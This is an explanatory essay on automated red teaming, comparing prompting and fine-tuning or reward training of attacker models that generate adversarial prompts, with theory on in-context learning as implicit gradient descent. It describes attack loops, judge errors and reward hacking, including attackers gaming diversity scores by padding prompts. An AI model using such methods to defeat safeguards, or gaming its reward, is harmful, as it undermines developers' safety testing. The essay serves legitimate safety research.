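# In-context learning and fine-tuning as ways to make a language model generate adversarial prompts

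## The task and the two ways of adapting a model

Automated red teaming uses one language model to find the failures of another. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests and to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, but this training never covers every case. An adversarial prompt is an input written to make a model behave in a way its developer wants to prevent. Red teaming means searching for such failures on purpose, to measure and fix them. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a controlled process that developers typically run on their own models.

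People still do much of this work by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announces a model of the same name, trained to write adversarial prompts, and gives two reasons why hand work is not enough. Human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and they cannot supply adversarial prompts in the volume and variety needed to train a more robust model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in the technical paper on the same system, also titled *GPT-Red*, add that models trained on small collections of adversarial prompts quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

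### One pass through the loop

The automated procedure comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). An attacker writes a prompt $x$, the target (the model under test) produces an answer $y$, and a judge returns a score $r(x,y)$. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the target failed and 0 if it did not.

In one pass of the procedure in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker receives 96 descriptions of behaviour that the target should refuse and writes 16 prompts for each. The attacker is a 14-billion-parameter model from the open-weight Qwen2.5 family. The target, Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini, answers all 1,536 prompts, and a classifier from HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark, returns a success flag for each answer. The attacker receives only these flags as feedback,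 and its instructions contain no examples or descriptions of strategies.

Judges vary considerably in quality. The crudest search the answer for stock refusal phrases. As Lin and colleagues point out, this method misclassifies answers that comply in form but contain nothing harmful, and answers that open with a disclaimer and then comply. Other judges are general language models with grading instructions, or small classifiers trained for the purpose. Human reviewers are the usual gold standard, but having them read 1,536 answers per pass is impractical.

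The loop produces example prompts and scores for them, both of which could improve the attacker. A developer can add them to the attacker's prompt, which is in-context learning, or use them to update its weights, which is fine-tuning.

### Adapting through the prompt

In-context learning adapts a model through the contents of its prompt. People often use the term only for learning from demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task placed before the new case. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that the term should include any context that improves a model's later predictions, such as instructions and explanations. That definition also covers a log of earlier attempts with the judge's score for each.

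In-context learning changes the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while reading. The weights stay frozen, so the model retains nothing once the context is gone. The developer can save the text and send it again, but the model then has to process it again, and the text must fit within the maximum prompt length.

### Adapting through the weights

Supervised fine-tuning takes in demonstrations and changes the weights so that the model gives them higher probability. For $n$ demonstrations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an instruction $c$, the objective is

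$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_{i,t} \mid c,\, x_{i,<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of demonstration $i$, and $x_{i,<t}$ for the tokens before it. The judge does not appear in this formula. It may have helped to choose the demonstrations, but during training the model imitates all of them alike and gets no information about prompts of its own. Afterwards the developer can delete the demonstrations, since their effect persists in the weights.

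Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$, the correction is a multiple of the product $BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 5{,}000$ and the rank of 16 that Tava uses, LoRA trains 160,000 numbers for that matrix instead of 25 million. Switching the correction off restores the original model exactly, which makes before-and-after comparisons convenient.

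Most attackers in recent open research are trained with low-rank fine-tuning, so it matters whether this method weakens them. It apparently does not in reinforcement learning, where the AI company Thinking Machines reports in its documentation that low-rank training performs as well as full fine-tuning, even at small ranks. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Models that score equally on the training task may therefore behave differently outside it.

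Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The attacker writes prompts, the judge scores the results, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well. A common form of the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c),\; y \sim p_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which nobody can observe, from the score that training maximises, which is a proxy for it. A model can raise the proxy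 without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. The penalty is meant to prevent this, though some recent training recipes leave it out.

In practice the attacker learns from comparisons within a group. In Tava's set-up the 16 prompts for one behaviour form a group, and each prompt receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \eta},$$

its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (the tiny constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero). If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the tokens of the successes more likely and those of the failures less so. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. An attacker that never succeeds therefore cannot learn from a success flag. In Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*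 (2026), an earlier paper with the same kind of training, only 39% of groups carried any signal early on, against 89% by the end.

### Success, diversity and transfer

The attack success rate is the obvious measure, but it means little without the number of attempts. If a single attempt works with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts works with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, which is 98% when $p = 0.01$ and $k = 392$. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method scored 89%, in effect by taking the best of 392 answers per request, and its rival scored 31% with a single answer per request. The paper also tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 by sending it plain harmful requests, with no adversarial rewriting, 50 times each at a setting that makes its answers highly random.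 The model gave a harmful answer at least once for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% with one attempt per request.

Errors by the judge distort the rate as well. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of failure, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measurement is then

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

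Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two targets that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different errors on the two targets, the measured failure rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. They note that the same can happen between attackers. This is a problem when comparing prompting with reward training, because the errors probably favor an attacker that was trained on the judge's scores and could learn its mistakes. Testing with a second judge is a partial remedy. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains on scores from GPT-4.1 and tests with the HarmBench classifier, while Tava uses one classifier for both.

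An attacker can also reach a high success rate by repeating one prompt, an example of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few near-identical ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and measured diversity by the distance between the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Plain reward training reached 96% success with a diversity of 0.02. The same starting model with one example in its prompt reached 1% success with a diversity of 0.24. When success required the target to do the particular thing the attacker was assigned to bring about, the reward-trained attacker's success rate was 0.

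Tava's earlier paper tracks the same trade-off during training by dividing the average distance between prompts for the same behaviour by its value before training. Across three runs, this ratio fell to between 0.61 and 0.63, while success on the first attempt rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In Tava's follow-up, the ratio after twelve iterations was 0.50 with a frozen target and 0.89 with a target that kept learning. This suggests that the earlier drop did not happen because the target, which was also training, closed off all but a few strategies. The follow-up had only one run per condition, so its exact numbers deserve little weight.

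Diversity scores can also be gamed. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker can raise its score by padding prompts with arbitrary text, so they added a penalty for length. One of their baselines was varied according to the metric but looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

Transfer is how well prompts found against one target work on another. It matters to a developer whose next model does not exist yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker to write single prompts against GPT-4.1, where it succeeded about 79% of the time on two benchmarks. On three targets absent from its training, it succeeded between 61% and 78% of the time. Low transfer is not always a fault. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen targets, then replayed the prompts it had found for one target on the other eight. Many did not work, and they take this as a sign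 that the attacker had learned to probe each target for its own weaknesses.

### The gap, and what has to be equal

The gap is a fine-tuned model's performance minus that of the same starting model adapted only through its prompt. It can be calculated on any of the three measures, and it can be positive on one and negative on another. For example, in the figures from Beutel and colleagues, plain reward training is 95 points ahead on success but far behind on diversity.

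Many published comparisons do not quite measure the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their trained 14-billion-parameter attacker scored 55.8 points higher on one benchmark than the untrained model with the same instructions. But the trained attacker had learned from scored attempts against GPT-4.1, and the untrained one had seen none. The 55.8 points therefore include both the value of that information and the value of storing it in weights, and the design cannot separate them. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, between the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reward training and the same model with neither training nor examples. These studies test whether training helps, but not whether a good prompt would have helped as much. Testing that requires five things to be equal.

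The first factor is the starting model, including its willingness to do the task. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, training raised a smaller reasoning model's score from near zero to 79%. They attribute the low starting score to refusal, because the untrained model recognised the task as adversarial and censored itself. Some of the gain therefore came from willingness rather than skill. Willingness can't explain all of it, since models that had their refusals removed but weren't trained as attackers mostly scored below 30% in the same tests.

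Both methods should also get the same examples and equal feedback. Equal feedback means the same number of scored attempts and the same detail in each score, because a graded mark gives more information than a pass or fail. Strict equality is hard to arrange because a frozen model may not be able to take in all the attempts. Each run in Tava's earlier paper used 36,864 scored attempts. At the limit of 300 tokens per attempt, that could reach 11 million tokens, not counting the target's answers, so a frozen model would have to work from a selection or a summary.

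The two methods must also make the same number of queries to the target at test time, because the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, as the formula for repeated attempts shows. Wallace and colleagues handle this by plotting success against the number of queries. The last thing to match is compute, which the two methods use at different times. If training takes $F$ units of compute once and the extra text in a prompt adds $d$ units to every call, prompting uses less compute in total up to $F/d$ calls and more after that.

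Taken this way, the gap splits into two questions. The first is whether prompting with a set of examples matches supervised fine-tuning on the same set. *Active Attacks* (2025) comes close to testing this. It has one attacker that reads five demonstrations at a time and another that is fine-tuned on the two datasets they come from, though the fine-tuned attacker has seen far more of the data. The second question is whether a frozen model that reads its own scored attempts matches one trained with the score as a reward. The two answers could differ, because demonstrations and supervised fine-tuning both pass on what somebody already knew how to write, whereas a reward can lead an attacker to prompts that don't appear in anyone's examples.

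### The attacker's weights and the target's weights

Fine-tuning requires access to weights, and it is easy to lose track of whose. All the training above changes the attacker. The target can stay closed, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning shows why. Leaving the penalty aside, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x \mid c) \,\big].$$

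The only derivative on the right-hand side is that of the attacker's probabilities. The target affects the expression only through the score, so the tester needs only black-box access, which means being able to send the target a prompt and read its answer. Some other methods search for adversarial prompts by following the target's gradients. These require white-box access, which also lets the tester inspect the target's parameters.

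Bullwinkel and colleagues used open-weight Qwen models, which they could train freely, to attack GPT-4.1, a proprietary model. They could read GPT-4.1's answers but did not use its weights. Wallace and colleagues work at OpenAI, which owns both the attacker, GPT-Red, and its targets, but they still gave GPT-Red only a limited number of queries to each target, sometimes with the probabilities of the target's tokens.

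The choice between prompting and training therefore depends on the team's access to the attacker model. If a team can use its most capable model only through an interface that does not offer training, it can prompt that model to act as an attacker but cannot train it on a reward, however much access it has to the target.

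## Whether learning from a prompt is hidden gradient descent

If reading examples changed a model in the same way as training on them, a team that can prompt its most capable model but cannot train it would lose little. There is a theoretical reason to expect some similarity. Training mostly works by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified version of the layer language models use to read their context can give exactly the prediction that one such step would give. If real models did this as they read, prompting with demonstrations would be a form of supervised fine-tuning, and the gap between the two should be small.

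### One layer of attention as one gradient step

The result concerns linear regression, where the task is to find a weight vector $w$ such that $w^\top x$ is close to $y$. There are $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$ whose answer is unknown. Training would minimise the squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i .$$

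Starting from $w = 0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the query is then

$$w_1^\top x_q = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i \,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

Language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with small feed-forward networks. In an attention layer, each position in the text computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every other position. The layer then adds up the value vectors of those positions, weighted by the dot products. Before this sum, standard attention applies the softmax function to the dot products, which makes them positive and sum to one, but linear attention skips this step.

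Suppose that each example enters the layer as a single vector $(x_i, y_i)$ and the query as $(x_q, 0)$. Choose the layer's matrices so that keys and queries keep only the $x$ part and values keep only the $y$ part, multiplied by $\eta$. The output at the query's position is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\eta\, y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_q),$$

which is the same expression. The two routes differ only in the order of operations. Training first adds the examples up into a weight vector and then multiplies it by the query, while attention compares the query with each example and then adds up.

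Take the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a step size of 0.1 and the query 3. The rule behind the examples is doubling, so the right answer is 6. One gradient step gives $w_1 = 0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1.0$ and a prediction of 3.0. Attention compares the query with the two inputs and gets $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$. It weights the answers by these numbers, which gives $2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6 = 30$, and multiplies by 0.1 to get 3.0. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples instead of adding it up. With two examples this halves the step, and both routes would give 1.5.)

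One step covers only half the distance to the right answer. At $w = 1$ the gradient is $(1-2)\times 1 + (2-4) \times 2 = -5$, so a second step moves the weight to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A second attention layer can do the same, because the first layer updates every position, including the examples. It subtracts the first step's prediction from each example's answer, so $(1,2)$ becomes $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$ becomes $(2,2)$. The second layer applies the same operation to these remainders and outputs $0.1 \times (1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6) = 1.5$, bringing the total to 4.5. Each further layer can add another step.

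This only shows that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear-attention layers on a stream of regression problems, each with a new hidden rule, and found that the trained layers matched one gradient step almost perfectly. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, explained this result by proving that when the inputs and the hidden rules both come from standard normal distributions, a single layer minimizes expected error by taking one gradient step from zero, at a particular step size. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer still takes one step but rescales it by direction.

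"Optimal" here means the best that one such layer can do. The best possible predictor for these problems is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Computing it requires a matrix inverse, which a single linear layer cannot represent. Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear rules with nonlinear ones, such as random neural networks, and the optimal layer still took one step of gradient descent for linear regression.

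The results for deeper models are weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues report that trained models with several linear layers match one gradient step per layer, or improve on those steps by correcting for curvature. According to Mahankali and colleagues, a parallel paper by Ahn and colleagues proved that two steps are optimal for two layers of a restricted form. For $k$ layers, it proved only that $k$ steps correspond to a point where the training gradient is zero, which need not be the best solution.

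### From regression to language models

None of these models had read any text. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the argument to language models of the GPT type. They dropped the softmax, which lets the attention output for a query vector $q$ split into two parts:

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\, q .$$

Here $W_0$ represents what the layer would do without demonstrations, $x'_i$ are the vectors for the demonstration tokens, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the matrices that produce keys and values. The sum has the same form as a gradient descent weight update, which is also a sum of products of two vectors. Dai and colleagues therefore describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. However, the formula alone does not show that the update reduces any error. In the regression case, the matrices were chosen or trained so that it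 would.

The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets, with up to 32 demonstrations. They restricted fine-tuning to make it comparable to prompting. It could change only the key and value matrices, and it made a single pass over the same demonstrations as the prompt, in the same order and format. Of the test questions that the model got wrong at first but right after fine-tuning, prompting also got 86% right with the smaller model and 89% with the larger. Some of that overlap would occur even between unrelated methods, since prompting answered about three quarters of all the questions correctly with the smaller model. The two methods also shifted the attention outputs in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with roughly zero for random shifts.

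Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found problems with this evidence. Dai and colleagues had normalised the attention outputs before subtracting the baseline, which leaves part of the baseline in both differences and makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random shifts, if large enough, can score 0.25 on this measure, more than either average above. Without the normalisation, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

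They also ran the comparison on transformers with untrained weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. On attention outputs, the untrained models scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention weights, the trained model was clearly ahead on two datasets. Most of the similarity evidently does not come from anything the model learned, though it may not be entirely an artefact.

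Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on the layers below it, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the change to a layer also depends on the layers above. This is because the error signal travels down from the output. They tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer learns only from its own prediction of the next token. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 on changes in attention weights. These scores are still low, so even this version describes in-context learning only loosely.

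### Tests on a model trained on natural text

The most direct test is in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024), which separates two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent, which the regression work supports. The second is that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The regression models are poor evidence for the second claim because they were trained only on sequences of regression examples.

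Shen and colleagues used LLaMa-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on four text-classification datasets. They gave it 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations in the prompt, or fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations at several learning rates. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model. In others they changed only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, where the regression theory suggests that a hidden learner might sit. They then compared the outputs on three metrics:

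- accuracy, with the model free to answer with any token in its vocabulary;
- token overlap, the share of the ten most probable next tokens that two outputs have in common;
- overlap cosine similarity, which measures how well the probabilities of those shared tokens agree.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three. Prompting was usually more accurate, and its accuracy rose faster as demonstrations were added. Reordering the demonstrations in the prompt also changed the outputs less than switching to fine-tuning did.

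The effect of example order is another argument against the equivalence. If two methods are equivalent, shuffling the examples must affect both equally. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order has no effect. In-context learning is known to be sensitive to order, and Shen and colleagues found that in LLaMa-7B it was more sensitive than two common variants of gradient descent. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes work that partly reconciles order sensitivity with gradient descent. In a model where each token can attend only to earlier ones, the regression construction yields online gradient descent, which processes the examples one at a time. But its step size never shrinks, so it is not guaranteed to converge on the best solution.

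These results rule out a full equivalence in LLaMa-7B, but they are weaker evidence against a looser one. The theory concerns one or a few gradient steps, whereas Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over at most eight examples to make sure the model converged. A model trained for that long on so little data will overfit. On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, fine-tuning on 8 examples reached 42% accuracy and fine-tuning on 512 reached 69%. The overlap metrics are also very strict. Shen and colleagues compared versions of the model fine-tuned at different learning rates and stages of training, and most pairs of these also had little overlap.

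If reading a text already has the effect of gradient steps, adding real gradient steps during reading should help little. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tested this on several model families. In models with standard softmax attention, the extra steps cut the prediction error over a document by 5–20% and did better than attention over the full text. In hybrid models that use linear attention, the gain was below 1%. These results fit the theory rather well where its assumptions hold. They also suggest that attention in softmax models, which most of the studies above used, doesn't achieve everything that gradient steps can.

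### A prompt written as a weight update

Since 2025, a group of theorems has made a different claim, which is exact and needs no linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the vector that an attention layer passes to the feed-forward network after it. Call this vector $a$ when the prompt contains only the question, and $a_C$ when demonstrations come first. The network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$, so the demonstrations change $Wa$ into $Wa_C$. The same result follows without any demonstrations if $W$ changes by

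$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ confirms this. The product is $W(a_C - a)$, because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, so $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa_C$. The change has rank one, the lowest rank a LoRA correction can have, and it is the smallest change to $W$ that has this effect. When the block also has a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, a vector must change as well.

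Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the theorem to any token and any block of a transformer. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to the designs of current open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama. To test this numerically, they removed the prompt from a small Gemma 3 model's input and applied the calculated changes to its weights instead. At high numerical precision, the altered model chose the same token as the original model with the prompt at every step. At lower precision, it did so 87.5% of the time, but a more stable form of the update raised this to 100%.

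The theorem of Dherin and colleagues holds for any prompt, including one without examples, and for any weights, including random ones, so it is just as true of a model that learns nothing from its context. They also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but note that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient steps on a loss chosen to fit. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise caution that a model need not carry out the learning algorithm that the equations describe.

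The update also depends on the query, because a different query gives a different $a$ and so a different $\Delta W$. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate the changes for every token they generated, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all inputs. Dherin and colleagues tried to address this difference by fitting a single fixed update to up to 100 queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, the fixed update came close to the effect of the full prompt, even on new queries. In the same kind of regression task, they also found that the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those of real fine-tuning, which is evidence of learning, but only in models trained for the purpose.

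### Inferring which task it is

The rival account holds that demonstrations mainly help a model to work out which of the tasks it already knows is in front of it. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, sets the two accounts side by side and traces this one to Xie and colleagues, who treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference over a hidden task. With demonstrations $D$ and possible tasks $\tau$, the prediction is

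$$p(y \mid x_q, D) = \sum_{\tau} p(y \mid x_q, \tau)\; p(\tau \mid D).$$

The model learned the first factor, how to do each task, during its original training. The demonstrations affect only the second factor, the probability of each task.

The earlier example gives very different predictions here. Suppose a model knows two tasks, doubling a number and adding one to it, and considers them equally likely. The pair $(1,2)$ fits both, so after one example the prediction for 3 is split evenly between 6 and 4. The pair $(2,4)$ fits only doubling. If a task gives its proper answer 99% of the time, the probability of doubling is now at least 99%, and the model predicts 6. Gradient descent predicted 3.0 after one step and 4.5 after two. But if the true rule were tripling, gradient descent would move towards it, while neither task this model knows would fit.

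Some evidence favours task inference in real language models. Ott cites experiments by Min and colleagues in which the format of the demonstrations often mattered more than whether their answers were correct. That would be odd if the model were fitting those answers by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also lean towards task inference, because a model that only has to recognise a task needs few examples, and in their tests a handful of demonstrations in the prompt did about as well as several hundred used for fine-tuning.

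The two accounts can be compatible. In the regression problems, ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer, and gradient steps are one way to approach it. Shen and colleagues note that Akyürek and colleagues had earlier found behaviour like gradient descent only in small transformers, while larger ones came closer to the Bayesian optimum. A large language model may well do some of both, depending on how familiar the task is.

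If demonstrations mostly select a task, they should help an attacker model much more when its original training covered something similar to writing adversarial prompts than when it lacks the skill. Fine-tuning could in principle build that skill over many steps.

### Demonstrations and scores

The theory supports an analogy between prompting with demonstrations and a few steps of supervised fine-tuning on them. If every layer performed one step, the 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 could take only 32 steps, whereas a fine-tuning run can continue for as long as it is useful. The analogy also seems to weaken as learning proceeds. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found that the probabilities the two methods assign to the same strings become less correlated as the number of examples grows.

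None of the results so far extends to reinforcement learning. In the regression construction, each example comes with its correct answer and the gradient step moves the prediction closer to that answer, but reinforcement learning provides only scores.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, offer a partial bridge for prompts that contain scored attempts. Let $y_i$ now be a vector that represents attempt $i$, and $r_i$ its score. They construct a linear-attention layer that uses the scores as weights, so that it shifts the model's internal state by

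$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, y_i ,$$

which moves it towards the attempts that scored well. If the scores have their mean subtracted and the output layer is simplified, this equals one step of REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for learning from a reward, applied to the internal state instead of the weights.

Kaneko and Baldwin also looked for the effect in five open-weight models. On reading-comprehension and arithmetic tasks, the scores in the prompt correlated at 0.49 to 0.74 with the change in each attempt's probability, and shuffling the scores removed the correlation. They also compared the prompt with one real REINFORCE step on the same eight attempts. The two changed the attempts' probabilities in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.45 for every model and task. So scores in a prompt affect a model roughly as a single step of reward training would.

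But much of the power of reward training comes from repetition. After each step, the updated model writes new attempts, which can differ from anything it would have written before, whereas a frozen model starts every round from the same weights. Kaneko and Baldwin state that their theorem does not guarantee improvement over repeated rounds. Theory therefore gives some reason to expect a prompt with a few demonstrations to do about as well as brief supervised fine-tuning on them, but no comparable reason to expect a frozen attacker to keep up with one trained on a reward.

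## Accuracy as the number of examples grows

Theory does not settle how prompting and supervised fine-tuning compare at thirty or a thousand demonstrations. Researchers have mostly studied this on ordinary tasks such as classification, translation and logic puzzles, where they can easily score the answers and give both methods the same data. Their results contradicted each other for several years.

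### Why earlier studies disagreed

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 20 to 70 examples per task. The fine-tuned model beat prompted models up to 16 times its size. But T0's makers had already trained it on a broad mixture of tasks written as prompts, so the result reflects the choice of model as well as the method.

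Other comparisons were unequal in the opposite direction. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of them prompted a large model, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as a 350-million-parameter RoBERTa. The paper instead compared the two methods on the same seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples. The methods scored about the same on new questions from the same datasets. However, 16 examples was close to the most a prompt could hold, because OPT reads at most 2,048 tokens and 32 examples from one of the datasets did not fit.

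By 2024, some models could read prompts with a thousand examples or more. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that accuracy could keep rising past 2,000 examples. With a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five classification datasets. On most of the datasets, fine-tuning with LoRA never matched the accuracy of prompting. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best result, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. Its lower accuracy with fewer examples may be partly due to the set-up, which trained a classifier with a separate output for each label. Fine-tuning did worst on the datasets with the most labels, and Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the classifier needed more data there.

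Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, reported the most striking result in favour of prompting. Their four tasks contained hidden shortcuts, such as an arithmetic expression in which a long term is always multiplied by zero. On three of the tasks, models with at most 32 examples in the prompt nearly always beat the same models fine-tuned on 1,600. On questions about relations between entities, for example, Qwen1.5-7B scored 98% with prompting and 79% with fine-tuning. On the arithmetic task, fine-tuning won in four of the seven models, often by a wide margin. Fine-tuning made only one pass over the data, in batches of eight, for a total of 200 updates.

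Ghosh and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to faults like these and set three conditions for a fair comparison:

- The task needs a precise definition, and it should not depend on how a model interprets an instruction or on whether it saw the test data in its original training.
- Both methods need the same examples, and each should run at its own best settings.
- The score has to mean the same thing for a prompted model and a fine-tuned one.

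### The crossover on Big-Bench Hard

In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) chose their settings with particular care. They tested Google's open-weight Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, such as tracking shuffled objects and closing nested brackets. This collection was difficult for the best models of 2022. Most of the tasks have 250 examples, and they kept 100 of these for testing, which left about 150 to learn from.

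Fine-tuning requires a choice of learning rate and number of passes over the data. The usual way to choose is to compare results on a separate validation set, but a developer with 30 examples can hardly spare any. Bornschein and colleagues instead fed the examples to the model one after another. Each example first served as a test question and then joined the training data. For settings $h$, the score is

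$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i = y_i\big], \qquad \hat y_i \sim p_{\theta^{h}_{i-1}}(\cdot \mid x_i),$$

where $\theta^{h}_{i-1}$ are the weights after training on the first $i-1$ examples. The model has never trained on the question it is answering, yet by the end it has trained on all $N$ examples. Bornschein and colleagues ran 15 combinations of settings for each task and kept the one with the highest score. They then measured accuracy on the 100 test questions, averaged over five runs, with an uncertainty of about two points.

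| Average accuracy, 23 tasks | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 examples, prompted | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| 30 examples, fine-tuned | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
| 30 examples, both combined | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| About 150 examples, prompted | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| About 150 examples, fine-tuned | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| About 150 examples, both combined | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

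With 30 examples, prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning at every model size, though the difference for the 27B model is within the uncertainty. With 150 examples, fine-tuning was more accurate by 13 points for the two smaller models and by 8 for the largest. Almost all of this change came from improvement in the fine-tuned models, as the prompted models' accuracy barely changed. The table gives each prompted model's best result with 1 to 100 examples in the prompt, so overlong prompts don't explain the lack of improvement. If the gap changes linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, the two methods are equally accurate at about 40 examples for the 27B model, 45 for the 9B and 60 for the 2B.

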